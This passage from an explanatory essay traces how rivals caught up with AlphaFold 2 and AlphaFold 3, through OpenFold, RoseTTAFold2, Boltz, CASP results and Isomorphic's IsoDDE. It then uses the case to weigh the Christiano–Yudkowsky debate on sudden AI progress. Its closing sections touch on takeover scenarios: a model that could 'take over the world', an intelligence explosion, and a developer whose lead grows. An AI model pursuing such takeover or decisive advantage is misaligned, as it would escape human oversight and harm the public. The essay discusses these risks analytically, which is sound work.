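The network did worse when trained on about 6,400 chains from 10% of the topologies than on 5,000 chains drawn at random. It could still predict many folds that were absent from its training data. A version trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices scored 0.69 on the CAMEO set, and one trained almost entirely on sheets scored 0.71. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur in proteins with very different overall shapes.

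Other groups therefore had enough experimental structures to build a much better predictor. The PDB passed 10,000 structures around 2000, although many were near-duplicates. The public set of 15,000 sequences that *PSP* described as too small might also have been enough for a first test of AlphaFold 2's design.

This conclusion is limited because OpenFold still had full alignments for every protein. These contain a lot of structural information and were not available in 2000, when sequence databases were too small. The team also stopped training the small-data models early, at scores of 0.81 or below, whereas a fully trained OpenFold scores 0.90 on the same proteins. Nobody knows whether 10,000 chains would be enough for that last improvement, which brings predictions close to experiment. Models from short training runs also failed to learn uncommon structures and were worse at recognising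 which of several candidate structures for a protein was best.

### Language models and RoseTTAFold2

ESMFold and OmegaFold, both released in July 2022, replaced the alignment with a protein language model. This network is trained on the same hidden-residue task as AlphaFold 2, but on many millions of individual sequences instead of alignments. Its weights store some of the co-evolution information, so the two systems need only the target's own sequence. They run much faster because they skip the database search.

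OmegaFold's developers reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's on recently solved structures. The CASP15 results gave little support to such claims for language models in general. Only two entries relied exclusively on language models, and neither was OmegaFold. The better one, ESM-single-sequence, used Meta's method and came 74th out of 118. Its median GDT_TS was about 8 points below standard AlphaFold 2's, but the comparison is not exact because the entry attempted only 93 of the 109 units.

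Simpkin and colleagues found that language models came close to the alignment-based methods on proteins with many known relatives but fell further behind on proteins with few. Developers had expected language models to do comparatively well on proteins with few relatives, because AlphaFold 2 has few related sequences to use for them. Language models probably do poorly on these proteins for a similar reason, since their training data contains few similar sequences.

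Baker's entry, which used RoseTTAFold2, was the most successful method at CASP15 that the assessors considered entirely independent of AlphaFold 2. It finished 28th, but many of the groups above it had started from AlphaFold 2 and improved on it, so the rank alone doesn't show whether it was less accurate than a standard AlphaFold 2 run.

The group published RoseTTAFold2 in May 2023 and reported that it matched AlphaFold 2 on single proteins and AlphaFold-Multimer on complexes. It kept the three-track design of the original RoseTTAFold and used neither invariant point attention nor triangle attention. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2's accuracy doesn't require its exact architecture. It is weaker evidence that another group could have reached that accuracy alone, because the published version was not entirely independent of AlphaFold 2. *RosettaFold 2 released* (boboviz, 2023), a post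 on a message board run by Baker's laboratory, quotes the developers' summary, which lists three features taken from AlphaFold 2: the frame-aligned point error, recycling, and training on structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted.

### How much did the catch-up depend on publication?

Every system that matched AlphaFold 2 relied on something DeepMind had published. ColabFold and most of the leading CASP15 entries depended on AlphaFold 2's weights. Uni-Fold began as a modified copy of DeepMind's code, and ESMFold built on OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2.

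Even OpenFold did not repeat all of DeepMind's work. For self-distillation, its team used AlphaFold 2's released weights to predict structures for about 270,000 alignments, instead of training a first network of its own. *OpenProteinSet*, the companion paper on the training data, explains that training the full model from scratch would have cost too much. OpenFold's parity therefore shows that DeepMind's design and training procedure work as described, but not that public structures and sequences alone are enough to reproduce the result.

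If DeepMind had published the paper but withheld the code and weights, other groups would probably still have reproduced AlphaFold 2, but later. They would have had to train their own first network. That might have been feasible, since OpenFold reached 95% of its final accuracy in 2,500 GPU-hours, although a less accurate first network would have passed more errors on to the second. They would also have had to do more guesswork. OpenFold's team started with the same sequence database as DeepMind but got 270,262 alignments instead of 355,993, and suspects that an ambiguous description in DeepMind's paper caused the difference.

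Other groups would have taken longer to match AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's paper. The original RoseTTAFold, the only strong system that a rival built before the paper was published, did not match AlphaFold 2, and its successor did so only after adopting methods from the paper.

Publication may also have slowed work on alternatives. Once anyone could download AlphaFold 2, a laboratory had much less reason to spend two years building an equivalent, and the groups at CASP15 got better results by improving the alignments they gave it. The 30 months to RoseTTAFold2 therefore don't measure how long a determined rival would have needed without DeepMind's help. That rival would have had more reason to build its own system but far less information about how to do it.

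## How long did AlphaFold 3's lead last?

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. Rivals of similar design appeared within about four months, but nearly two years later the public copies had still not quite matched it. Other groups therefore came close sooner than they had after AlphaFold 2, but took longer to match it. Unlike with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind published a detailed paper on the first day but withheld the code and weights.

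### Drugs, DNA and diffusion

AlphaFold 2 predicted only the structures of proteins, while AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. Demis Hassabis told Fortune (2024) that these predictions were "incredibly important for drug discovery". For interactions between proteins and other kinds of molecules, the developers reported an improvement of at least 50% over existing methods. This gain is relative, so if the best earlier tool succeeded 40% of the time on a task, AlphaFold 3 would succeed at least 60% of the time.

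AlphaFold 2 builds a structure by moving one rigid triangle per residue. That doesn't work for a drug molecule, which has no residues, so AlphaFold 3 places individual atoms with a diffusion module, a type of network best known from image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the true atom positions:

x_noisy = x_true + σε

Here ε is a random displacement for each atom and σ sets its size. The network learns to recover the true positions from the noisy ones. To predict a new structure, it starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in many small steps, settling the overall arrangement first and then the details. Different starting clouds can lead to different structures, so users often generate many and keep the one with the highest confidence score. A comparison between two such systems is therefore fair only if both generate the same number of structures.

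AlphaFold 3 also replaced the Evoformer with a simpler stack called the Pairformer, which refines the pair table without carrying the whole alignment along. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* presents this as a way to cope with proteins that have no shared evolutionary history, such as an antibody and its target (the antigen). The body makes antibodies by shuffling and mutating genes, so an alignment contains no linked mutations between the two. couteiral argues that AlphaFold 3 still works mainly by using co-evolution. Both descriptions are partly right, since a small separate module processes the alignment before the Pairformer starts.

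### Six followers in 17 months

At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free web server for non-commercial research. Many scientists protested that *Nature* had published a result nobody could reproduce. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and gave academics the weights on request. The terms of use forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

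By then other teams had rebuilt much of the system from the paper.

| System | Developer | First release or preprint | Months after AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 4 |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 |
| Boltz-2 | MIT | June 2025 | 13 |
| OpenFold3, preview | OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | 17 |

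The quality of these systems is harder to establish than their release dates. couteiral estimates that several were "90% there" within a year, but that AlphaFold 3 remained more accurate overall, with OpenFold3 getting closer. That estimate is an expert's impression, not a score. In February 2026, 21 months after the launch, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* still described the copies as close to fully matching AlphaFold 3.

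Antibodies were the clearest weakness. Isomorphic Labs (2026) tested several systems on 334 antibody–antigen complexes unlike those in the training data, and counted how often each produced a very accurate model (a DockQ score above 0.8). Its own new system did so 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. These figures imply that AlphaFold 3 succeeded about 8.6 times as often as Boltz-2, even though Boltz-2 came out more than a year later. Isomorphic helped to develop AlphaFold 3, so it is not a neutral judge, and a strict cut-off can exaggerate a gap, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

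Boltz-2 had meanwhile gone beyond AlphaFold 3 by predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein as well as where. Drug designers need both, and they had mostly relied on slow physics simulations to estimate the strength.

OpenFold3 is the most complete reproduction. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, dates its first release to October 2025. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes a second version that comes with the training code and all the data, so another group could repeat the training from scratch. The team calls it the best academic reproduction of AlphaFold 3 so far, but being better than other academic reproductions doesn't establish that it equals the original.

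The copies also share AlphaFold 3's faults. couteiral describes a test on CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket. Researchers changed every residue in the pocket to glycine, which has no side chain, and so removed most of what holds ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Baker's RoseTTAFold All-Atom all still placed ATP in its original position. The researchers then filled the pocket with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings leave no room for ATP, and the models still put it inside. The networks had apparently learned where ATP sits in proteins of this family without learning what holds it there. Scores on familiar proteins can therefore overstate how well any of these systems would handle a new drug target.

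### CASP16 and CASP17

CASP16 took place in the summer of 2024, just after AlphaFold 3 came out, and tested it blind. CASP's *3D structure evaluation* lists results for an entry named AF3-server, and many groups built AlphaFold 3 into their own methods. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that most entrants, especially the more successful ones, used at least one version of AlphaFold. The ranking therefore mostly compared different ways of using DeepMind's work, as it had in 2022.

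For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant predicted the correct fold for every evaluation unit. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see hardly any room for improvement in the backbone. AlphaFold 3 had a clearer advantage with small molecules, where it outperformed many of the participants. Antibodies and large assemblies remained difficult for everyone.

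CASP (2026) says the results of the round as a whole suggest a plateau after the big gains of 2020 and 2022. Deep-learning methods often fell short of experimental accuracy for small molecules, particularly when the PDB held nothing similar. For RNA and DNA they were usually no better than older approaches, and both kinds of method failed badly without a related structure to draw on. AlphaFold 3 had extended prediction to these molecules, but not with the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved for proteins.

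CASP17 therefore concentrated on what deep learning still does badly. It added a category for immune complexes and asked laboratories for proteins with few relatives, such as viral ones. It also withheld the stoichiometry at first, so entrants had to work out how many copies of each chain a complex contains. In a second stage, it gave them the answer and a large set of AlphaFold-based models from a team called MassiveFold.

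The first results came out at the end of November 2026. According to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place for single proteins, stoichiometry, complexes and immune complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, searches for additional related sequences, runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best candidate. The leading groups at CASP15 had used much the same approach.

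The Xinhua report relies on information from the winning side and gives ranks without scores, so a first place in immune complexes could mean that the team largely solved the problem or that it failed a little less often than the others. The report doesn't establish whether the plateau of 2024 has ended.

### Isomorphic's private system

The strongest claim to a new lead comes from a system that outsiders can't run. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published a 27-page report on its drug-design engine, IsoDDE, with many results and very little about the method. Clinical Laboratory International gives these success rates from the report:

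| Test | AlphaFold 3 | IsoDDE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, small molecules least like the training data | 23.3% | 50% | 2.1 |
| FoldBench, antibody–antigen | 47.9% | 75.6% | 1.6 |
| FoldBench, small molecules | 64.9% | 76.0% | 1.2 |

The gain is largest where AlphaFold 3 was weakest. Runs N' Poses groups its cases by how closely they resemble known structures, and a system that had only memorised its training data would do badly in the least familiar group. Mohammed AlQuraishi told Scientific American that predicting such molecules is "the really hard problem", and that Isomorphic must have done something new. He called IsoDDE an advance on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, while couteiral called it "AlphaFold 3.5 in all but name".

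Researchers outside Isomorphic can only guess at the cause of the improvement, and they cannot test their guesses. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to its industrial partners' private structures, so better data might explain part of the gain. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data mattered much, because his team is still improving its models with public data. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, says only that the models are "profoundly different" from other efforts and that computing power, data and algorithms all contributed.

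Both tests are public, so outsiders can run AlphaFold 3 themselves and check its scores in the table. For IsoDDE's scores, they have to trust the company about which structures were in the training data, how many attempts the system had at each case, and whether it did worse on tests the report leaves out. Jaderberg also says the company has other versions of IsoDDE, including some for its partners, so the published scores may not apply to the versions it uses now.

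One of the report's examples is cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. Experimenters described a hidden second pocket in cereblon in 2026, and IsoDDE found it from the protein's sequence alone. Isomorphic announced this result after the experimenters' discovery, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made beforehand. The company also reports that IsoDDE beat all other deep-learning methods on CASP16's test of binding strength, but it did so more than a year after the round had ended, so IsoDDE was not tested blind as the 2024 entrants were.

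A company could prove its lead without revealing its method, as DeepMind did at CASP14, when AlphaFold 2's design was as secret as IsoDDE's is now. CASP asks entrants for a short abstract of their method, but not for code or weights.

Successful drugs would be another kind of evidence, though a slow and indirect one. Investors put $5 billion into Isomorphic in November 2026, when its own drug candidates had not yet entered human trials. They may have seen unpublished results, but they were investing in future drugs rather than in the company's rank in structure prediction.

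### A claim to have overtaken IsoDDE

Nine months after the IsoDDE report, Geodesic Intelligence said that its model NovaAtom-Lite had done better on one of the same tests, FoldBench's antibody–antigen cases. Portfolio's *Küszöbön az újabb tudományos áttörés* (2026) reports that the model predicted 79.1% of them correctly. The company has about 15 people, and its founder used to be a leading researcher at ByteDance.

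NovaAtom-Lite's lead of 3.5 percentage points over IsoDDE is small. Geodesic tested 172 cases, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*, so the lead comes to about six of them. If, for example, the two systems disagreed on 20 cases and NovaAtom-Lite was right on 13, a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. NovaAtom-Lite also does better when it makes more attempts, and Geodesic measured the score itself. The lead over AlphaFold 3, about 31 points, is much too large to be chance. Geodesic has opened the model for access, so other researchers can check whether the result holds.

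*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes another alternative, a structure model from the company Genesis Molecular AI. *OpenDDE-Preview* (2026), an open drug discovery system with downloadable weights, came out five months after IsoDDE, but its developers warn that it isn't ready for routine use.

### Why rivals approached faster and finished more slowly

The first strong rival to AlphaFold 2 appeared after 28 weeks, and the first claim to have matched it came nine months after DeepMind's paper. AlphaFold 3's first rivals appeared sooner, after about 16 weeks, but 21 months after the paper it was still unclear whether any of them had matched it.

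Other groups probably started quickly mainly because AlphaFold 3 was a smaller departure from published work than AlphaFold 2 had been. It kept the pair table and the triangle updates, and diffusion was already in wide use, including for designing proteins. A team that had retrained AlphaFold 2 already had the alignments, software and experience to begin. It also had a full description of AlphaFold 3 from the first day, whereas Baker's group had worked from a conference talk on AlphaFold 2.

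At least four teams produced competitors to AlphaFold 3 within eight months, whereas only one group had produced a strong competitor to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind released it. The restrictions on AlphaFold 3 probably encouraged them. Drug companies weren't allowed to use it commercially, so they would want an unrestricted copy. couteiral writes that Boltz won over the whole community almost overnight by making everything public. Keeping back the weights gave others a reason to build their own model, a reason that DeepMind had largely removed in the case of AlphaFold 2 by releasing it.

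Secrecy better explains the slow finish. OpenFold's developers checked their copy of AlphaFold 2 by running the original weights in it, and trained it on AlphaFold 2's predictions. Developers copying AlphaFold 3 could do neither at first, and the terms of the later release still prohibited training on its predictions. A small mistake in a rebuilt network can lower accuracy by a few points and be very hard to find without the original for comparison.

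The problem itself may also have been harder. Boltz-2 was exceptionally weak on antibodies, where co-evolution doesn't help. If missing weights were the only cause of the delay, the copies should have lagged by a similar amount on every kind of molecule. But this is only one case, and no blind test has compared all the copies, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from each cause.

couteiral expects secrecy to matter more from now on. He predicts that companies with billions to spend will stop sharing their methods, and that the field will make less progress for its money because each firm has to rediscover what the others know. NovaAtom-Lite would be an early counterexample if independent tests confirm its score, since a very small company would have caught up with a secret system, on one measure, in nine months.

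## What does the jump say about whether AI progress can be sudden?

AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that one laboratory can leap ahead on a single task, even one that many groups have worked on for decades. It is much weaker evidence that AI as a whole can leap, because sudden gains on separate tasks tend to average out. A general system that improved at many tasks at once might be an exception.

### Gradual gains or one leap

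Researchers who worry about very powerful AI disagree about how it will arrive. Some expect many developers to improve their systems in small steps, so each new system is only a little better than its rivals. Others expect one developer to find something that puts its system far ahead of everyone else's within months, or even hours. The best-known gradualist is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. His best-known opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

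Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines his view in terms of world economic output, which he expects to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that output currently doubles about every 25 years. On his view, annual growth would therefore rise from about 3% to about 19% before reaching 100%. Christiano still gives a sudden arrival a probability of about one in three.

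If progress is gradual, governments will see powerful AI coming and can test weaker systems first, but no single developer will control the outcome. If it is sudden, governments will have little warning, safety methods will have to be ready in advance, and the first developer may control the whole process.

### How Yudkowsky used AlphaFold 2

In September 2021, two months after DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then debated him in a chat room. They agreed that new technologies have precursors, but Yudkowsky objected that a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of its effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He wrote that AlphaFold 1 came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining a protein's structure.

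CASP14 supports him on this point. AlphaFold 2's models made it easy to solve the crystal structure of the receptor T1100, while the next best models scored more than two thirds as high but were almost no help in solving it.

Yudkowsky also used the case to argue against Robin Hanson, an economist with whom he had debated the speed of AI progress in 2008. He argued that Hanson's view implied somebody else should have had a system 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. Nobody did, at least for the hardest proteins, where the best of the leading rivals reached 73% of AlphaFold 2's average TM-score. On the easiest class the figure was 89%, so whether a nearly equal system already existed depends partly on which proteins one counts.

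He explained the gap by saying that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many ideas in one system. That was roughly true in 2020, when no other group had found the combination. But DeepMind was not the only group able to build such a system, since Baker's laboratory built RoseTTAFold within months of hearing an outline of the design.

AlphaFold 2 supports Yudkowsky's argument better than his favourite example, the sudden rise of humans compared with chimpanzees. Christiano replies to that example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so large gains remained available until evolution produced them by chance. In a later conversation with Christiano and Yudkowsky, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra said more generally that gradualists expect smooth progress on measures that many people are working hard to improve, but not on measures that hardly anyone cares about.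 Researchers had been trying to raise their CASP scores since the 1990s, and AlphaFold 2's jump was in those scores.

### The investment argument

Christiano's main reply is that large jumps are common only in fields where people have spent little. Many easy improvements in such a field are still untried, so a well-funded newcomer can make several at once, whereas competitors in a rich and crowded field have already made them. He described AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as the result of moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and thought that even this jump was worth only a few years of progress.

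Structure prediction before 2020 fits this description well, because drug companies stayed out of the field and DeepMind had far more hardware than the leading academic groups. AlphaFold 2's result was one to four years ahead of the recent trend. That is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and close to what Christiano said such a move should produce.

When Yudkowsky asked him later that month for examples of big leaps, Christiano said that AlphaFold "counts" and was probably an even bigger leap than the Transformer. He estimated that the Transformer had improved English-to-German translation about as much as 100 times more computing power would have. His only doubt about AlphaFold was how many people had worked on the systems it beat. OpenFold's small-data experiment supports his judgement of the leap's size, since AlphaFold 2's design roughly matched AlphaFold 1 with 1% of the training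 structures.

The second half of Christiano's argument is a forecast that companies will invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and eventually trillions, long before any system can transform the world. He said that smaller and smaller leaps would surprise him as investment grew. Within a few years, he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped as much as quadrupling spending on computing. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the discussion, added the statistical argument that when thousands or millions of people contribute, no single discovery makes much difference to the total.

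Protein structure prediction since 2021 gives this forecast some support. Far more money has gone into the field, and CASP's organisers saw signs of a plateau in 2024. But single-chain predictions were already close to experimental accuracy by then, so no amount of spending could have produced large gains on the main score. Isomorphic's private system may be a counterexample. If its results hold up, it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on the least familiar small molecules, when the field was already well funded.

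Christiano also proposed a test based on value. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it had succeeded. He guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth little, but said he did not know what it was good for.

A rough calculation suggests that the return could easily have been larger than he thought. Suppose the project cost $50 million, including salaries. At $120,000 per crystal structure, it would have repaid that sum tenfold by saving biologists about 4,200 experiments, or 1.2% of the 350,000 predictions DeepMind first released. But experimenters have since deposited more structures, not fewer, so this calculation doesn't measure AlphaFold 2's actual value. Most of the benefit has probably come from research that nobody would otherwise have done, and its value is much harder to estimate.

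### What insiders saw

Gradualists can also point out that the leap had visible precursors. Scores on the hardest targets had risen steeply in 2016 and 2018, and almost every part of AlphaFold 2 had appeared in earlier work. Outsiders could tell from these signs that progress was fast, but not how fast. Even AlQuraishi, who had followed the field closely and predicted further progress, was surprised by the result.

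Inside DeepMind, progress looked much more gradual. The new design was worse than AlphaFold 1 for months, then edged ahead and improved in many moderate steps. This is close to Christiano's view that new technologies usually start out slightly worse than the old ones and then overtake them.

Outsiders saw only two points on that curve, one in December 2018 and one in November 2020. Part of the apparent suddenness therefore came from the contest being held every two years and the company keeping its work private in between. The leap was still real for everyone else. A government watching an AI company from outside would be in the same position as the CASP assessors, and would get no warning from steady progress inside the company.

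Another argument that progress is gradual is how quickly others caught up. A strong rival appeared 28 weeks after CASP14, and the first claim to have matched AlphaFold 2 came after 17 months. But the systems that matched it all used something DeepMind had published. The quick catch-up is therefore good evidence that a lead can be short when the leader shares its methods, but not that rivals were about to match AlphaFold 2 on their own.

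### Where does the field end?

The protein case shows a weakness in the investment argument. After any leap, a gradualist can define the field narrowly enough to call it uncrowded.

| Boundary of the field | Effort before 2020 | Crowded? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that go from a full alignment to a structure | DeepMind and a few small projects | No |
| Protein structure prediction | Perhaps a few hundred researchers, plus DeepMind and Tencent | Moderately |
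| Finding protein structures by any method | Experiments that would cost about $20 billion to repeat | Yes |
| Machine learning | Most large technology companies | Yes |

AlphaFold 2 confirms that leaps happen in neglected fields if we use the first boundary, but with the third it is a leap in a field that had absorbed billions of dollars. The same ambiguity could arise with a future AI system. Even if the industry were spending trillions, a small group might find a method that nobody else was funding, and gradualists could then say that the method had been an uncrowded field all along.

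In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky similarly notes that companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with as much computing power was trying to build a system like it. He thinks advances often come from areas with too little investment for several groups to be trying the same thing. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, came from a tiny part of all the work on transport.

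The argument is still useful if people fix the boundary before they know the result. In 2018, somebody could have counted the researchers and computers devoted to structure prediction and concluded that a rich newcomer might do unusually well. Christiano's limit of four times the computing power is also a testable prediction. But anyone forecasting that AI as a whole will be too crowded for leaps must also assume that the decisive method will lie where most of the money is going. AlphaFold 2 doesn't support that assumption. Tencent gained little from spending heavily to enlarge the 2018 design, and the large gain came from a design that at first performed worse.

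### How an average can hide a leap

Both sides can be right about the same events if one looks at single tasks and the other at the total. Suppose an index averages the scores on 50 tasks, each marked from 0 to 100. Every month, one task leaps from 10 to 90 and the other 49 stay where they are. The index rises by

80 / 50 = 1.6 points

every month, or about 19 points a year. On a graph it is a straight line. Yet somebody who cares about only one of the tasks may see no progress for three years and then a rise of 80 points in a month.

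Leaps come at irregular times, but, as Shulman argues, a large number of them still adds up to a fairly steady total. If an average of 12 independent leaps happen each year, the yearly count will typically vary by three or four through chance, or about 30%. With an average of 1,200, it will typically vary by about 35, or 3%. On an index that averages scores on 50 tasks, AlphaFold 2's rise of 28 points on hard targets would have added about half a point.

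The calculation depends on the leaps being independent. If a new system raised 25 of the 50 tasks by 80 points in the same month, the index would jump by 40 points.

Capabilities can also jump while a measure of progress improves smoothly. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a language model whose error score falls by one point a year. The model might be useless at 80 and able to take over the world at 79, and nobody could have known in advance which point mattered. Christiano replied that his critics should name a measure they do care about, such as jobs replaced or money earned, and he would predict gradual progress on that too. CASP was unusual because predictors knew in advance that a score of about 90 would mean accuracy comparable to an experiment's, although they did not know when anyone would reach it.

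### Leaps and averages in 2026

Recent AI benchmarks show the same pattern of steady progress overall and sudden jumps in individual parts. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's newest model a score of 167 on this index. The company's GPT-5 had led with 150 in August 2025. The rise between the two models is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch finds since September 2024.

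Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed a very different pattern. The test measures whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported a best score of 0.5% for AI models available at the test's release in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% six weeks later. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, though Epoch corrected the problem set in between.

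| Measure | Earlier best | Later best | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 167 | 13 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | 62.7% | About 6 months |
| CASP free-modelling targets, GDT_TS | 58.9 | 87.0 | 2 years |

The scales differ, so the gains can't be compared directly. But scores on single benchmarks have still jumped despite heavy investment. In 2021, Christiano put annual spending on AI research at about $10 billion. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026.

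A gradualist could answer that ARC-AGI-3 was new, so hardly anyone had tried to improve on it before March, which is a smaller version of the boundary problem. The benchmark's designers also chose tasks that existing models could not do, so scores were bound to start low. The size of the jump also depends on the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks.

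The gains on ARC-AGI-3 were also less concentrated in one laboratory than those at CASP14. DeepMind produced nearly all of the rise in protein scores in 2020, whereas Anthropic had reached almost half of OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score six weeks before OpenAI achieved it. The overall lead in AI changes quickly too. On another combined index, run by Artificial Analysis, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on 7 September 2026, and by the end of the month a newer Anthropic model was 5 points ahead. By contrast, DeepMind was the only group with AlphaFold 2's accuracy for 32 weeks.

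Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question on which their forecasts differed. In comments on their exchange, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano settled on about 8%. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. That result should about double an observer's odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Gold came sooner than either man thought likely, but not without warning, since DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of it the year before.

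### A narrow tool and a general system

AlphaFold 2 was extremely good at predicting protein structures, one step in biological research, and its effect on the rest of biology depended on the other steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models how much AI can speed up a field of research, based on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

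A simplified case shows why the share matters so much. Suppose the tasks in a project have to be done one after another, and AI completes a share s of the work instantly. The project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If finding a protein's structure takes 5% of drug development time, doing it instantly shortens the whole project by only 5%. Yudkowsky accepted this limit, writing that AlphaFold 2 had not had much real-world impact because scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and most of the delay came from getting approval.

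A general system could take over many more of the steps, including the work of improving AI. If it takes over 50% of the work, the project runs twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% therefore speeds up the project far more than going from 0% to 9%, which makes it only 10% faster. So a steady increase in what AI can do could produce a sudden increase in the speed of research. Christiano answers that there would be plenty of warning, because systems that doubled the pace of research would come well before systems that multiplied it by a hundred. How much warning depends on how quickly the share rises, and AlphaFold 2 provides no evidence about that because it could not write code or design its own successor.

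AlphaFold 2's jump also doesn't show whether one discovery could improve many abilities at once. Yudkowsky thinks this happened in human evolution, when a fairly small change to an ape's brain led to mathematics, engineering and spaceflight. AlphaFold 2's improvement was confined to one field. Benchmark results from 2026 are slightly better evidence because they come from general systems. GPT-6 Astra set records on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, but Epoch's combined index rose at close to its usual rate. So far, jumps on individual tests have not produced a jump in overall ability, though a few years of steady growth can't rule out a future one.

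### Could a lead of months matter?

For 32 weeks, only DeepMind could predict protein structures with AlphaFold 2's accuracy. This lead brought it prestige but little lasting power. It could not use AlphaFold 2 to stop others from building something similar, and it chose to give the system away. Even if it had kept the model secret, other groups would have had RoseTTAFold and the usual experimental methods.

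The same 32-week lead would represent more progress if progress were faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If it took five years, each year would bring 20 years of progress at the old pace, and a 32-week lead would equal about 12 years of that progress.

Christiano's gradual account has a similar implication. In the 2021 exchange, he describes AI capabilities that double in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. A developer 32 weeks ahead would have a system about 1.5 times as capable as its rivals' at the first rate, 2.4 times at the second and 5.5 times at the third. The leader's advantage would grow this way without a secret breakthrough, just by staying 32 weeks ahead while the whole field sped up.

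Whether the leader could keep its lead is a separate question. AlphaFold 2's weights and predictions mostly helped DeepMind's rivals, who used them to run, check and train their own systems. A company with a general AI system could instead keep it private and use it to speed up only its own research. Its rivals would then have to catch up without access to the system, as Baker's laboratory did after the conference talk, but the leader's own progress would be accelerating.
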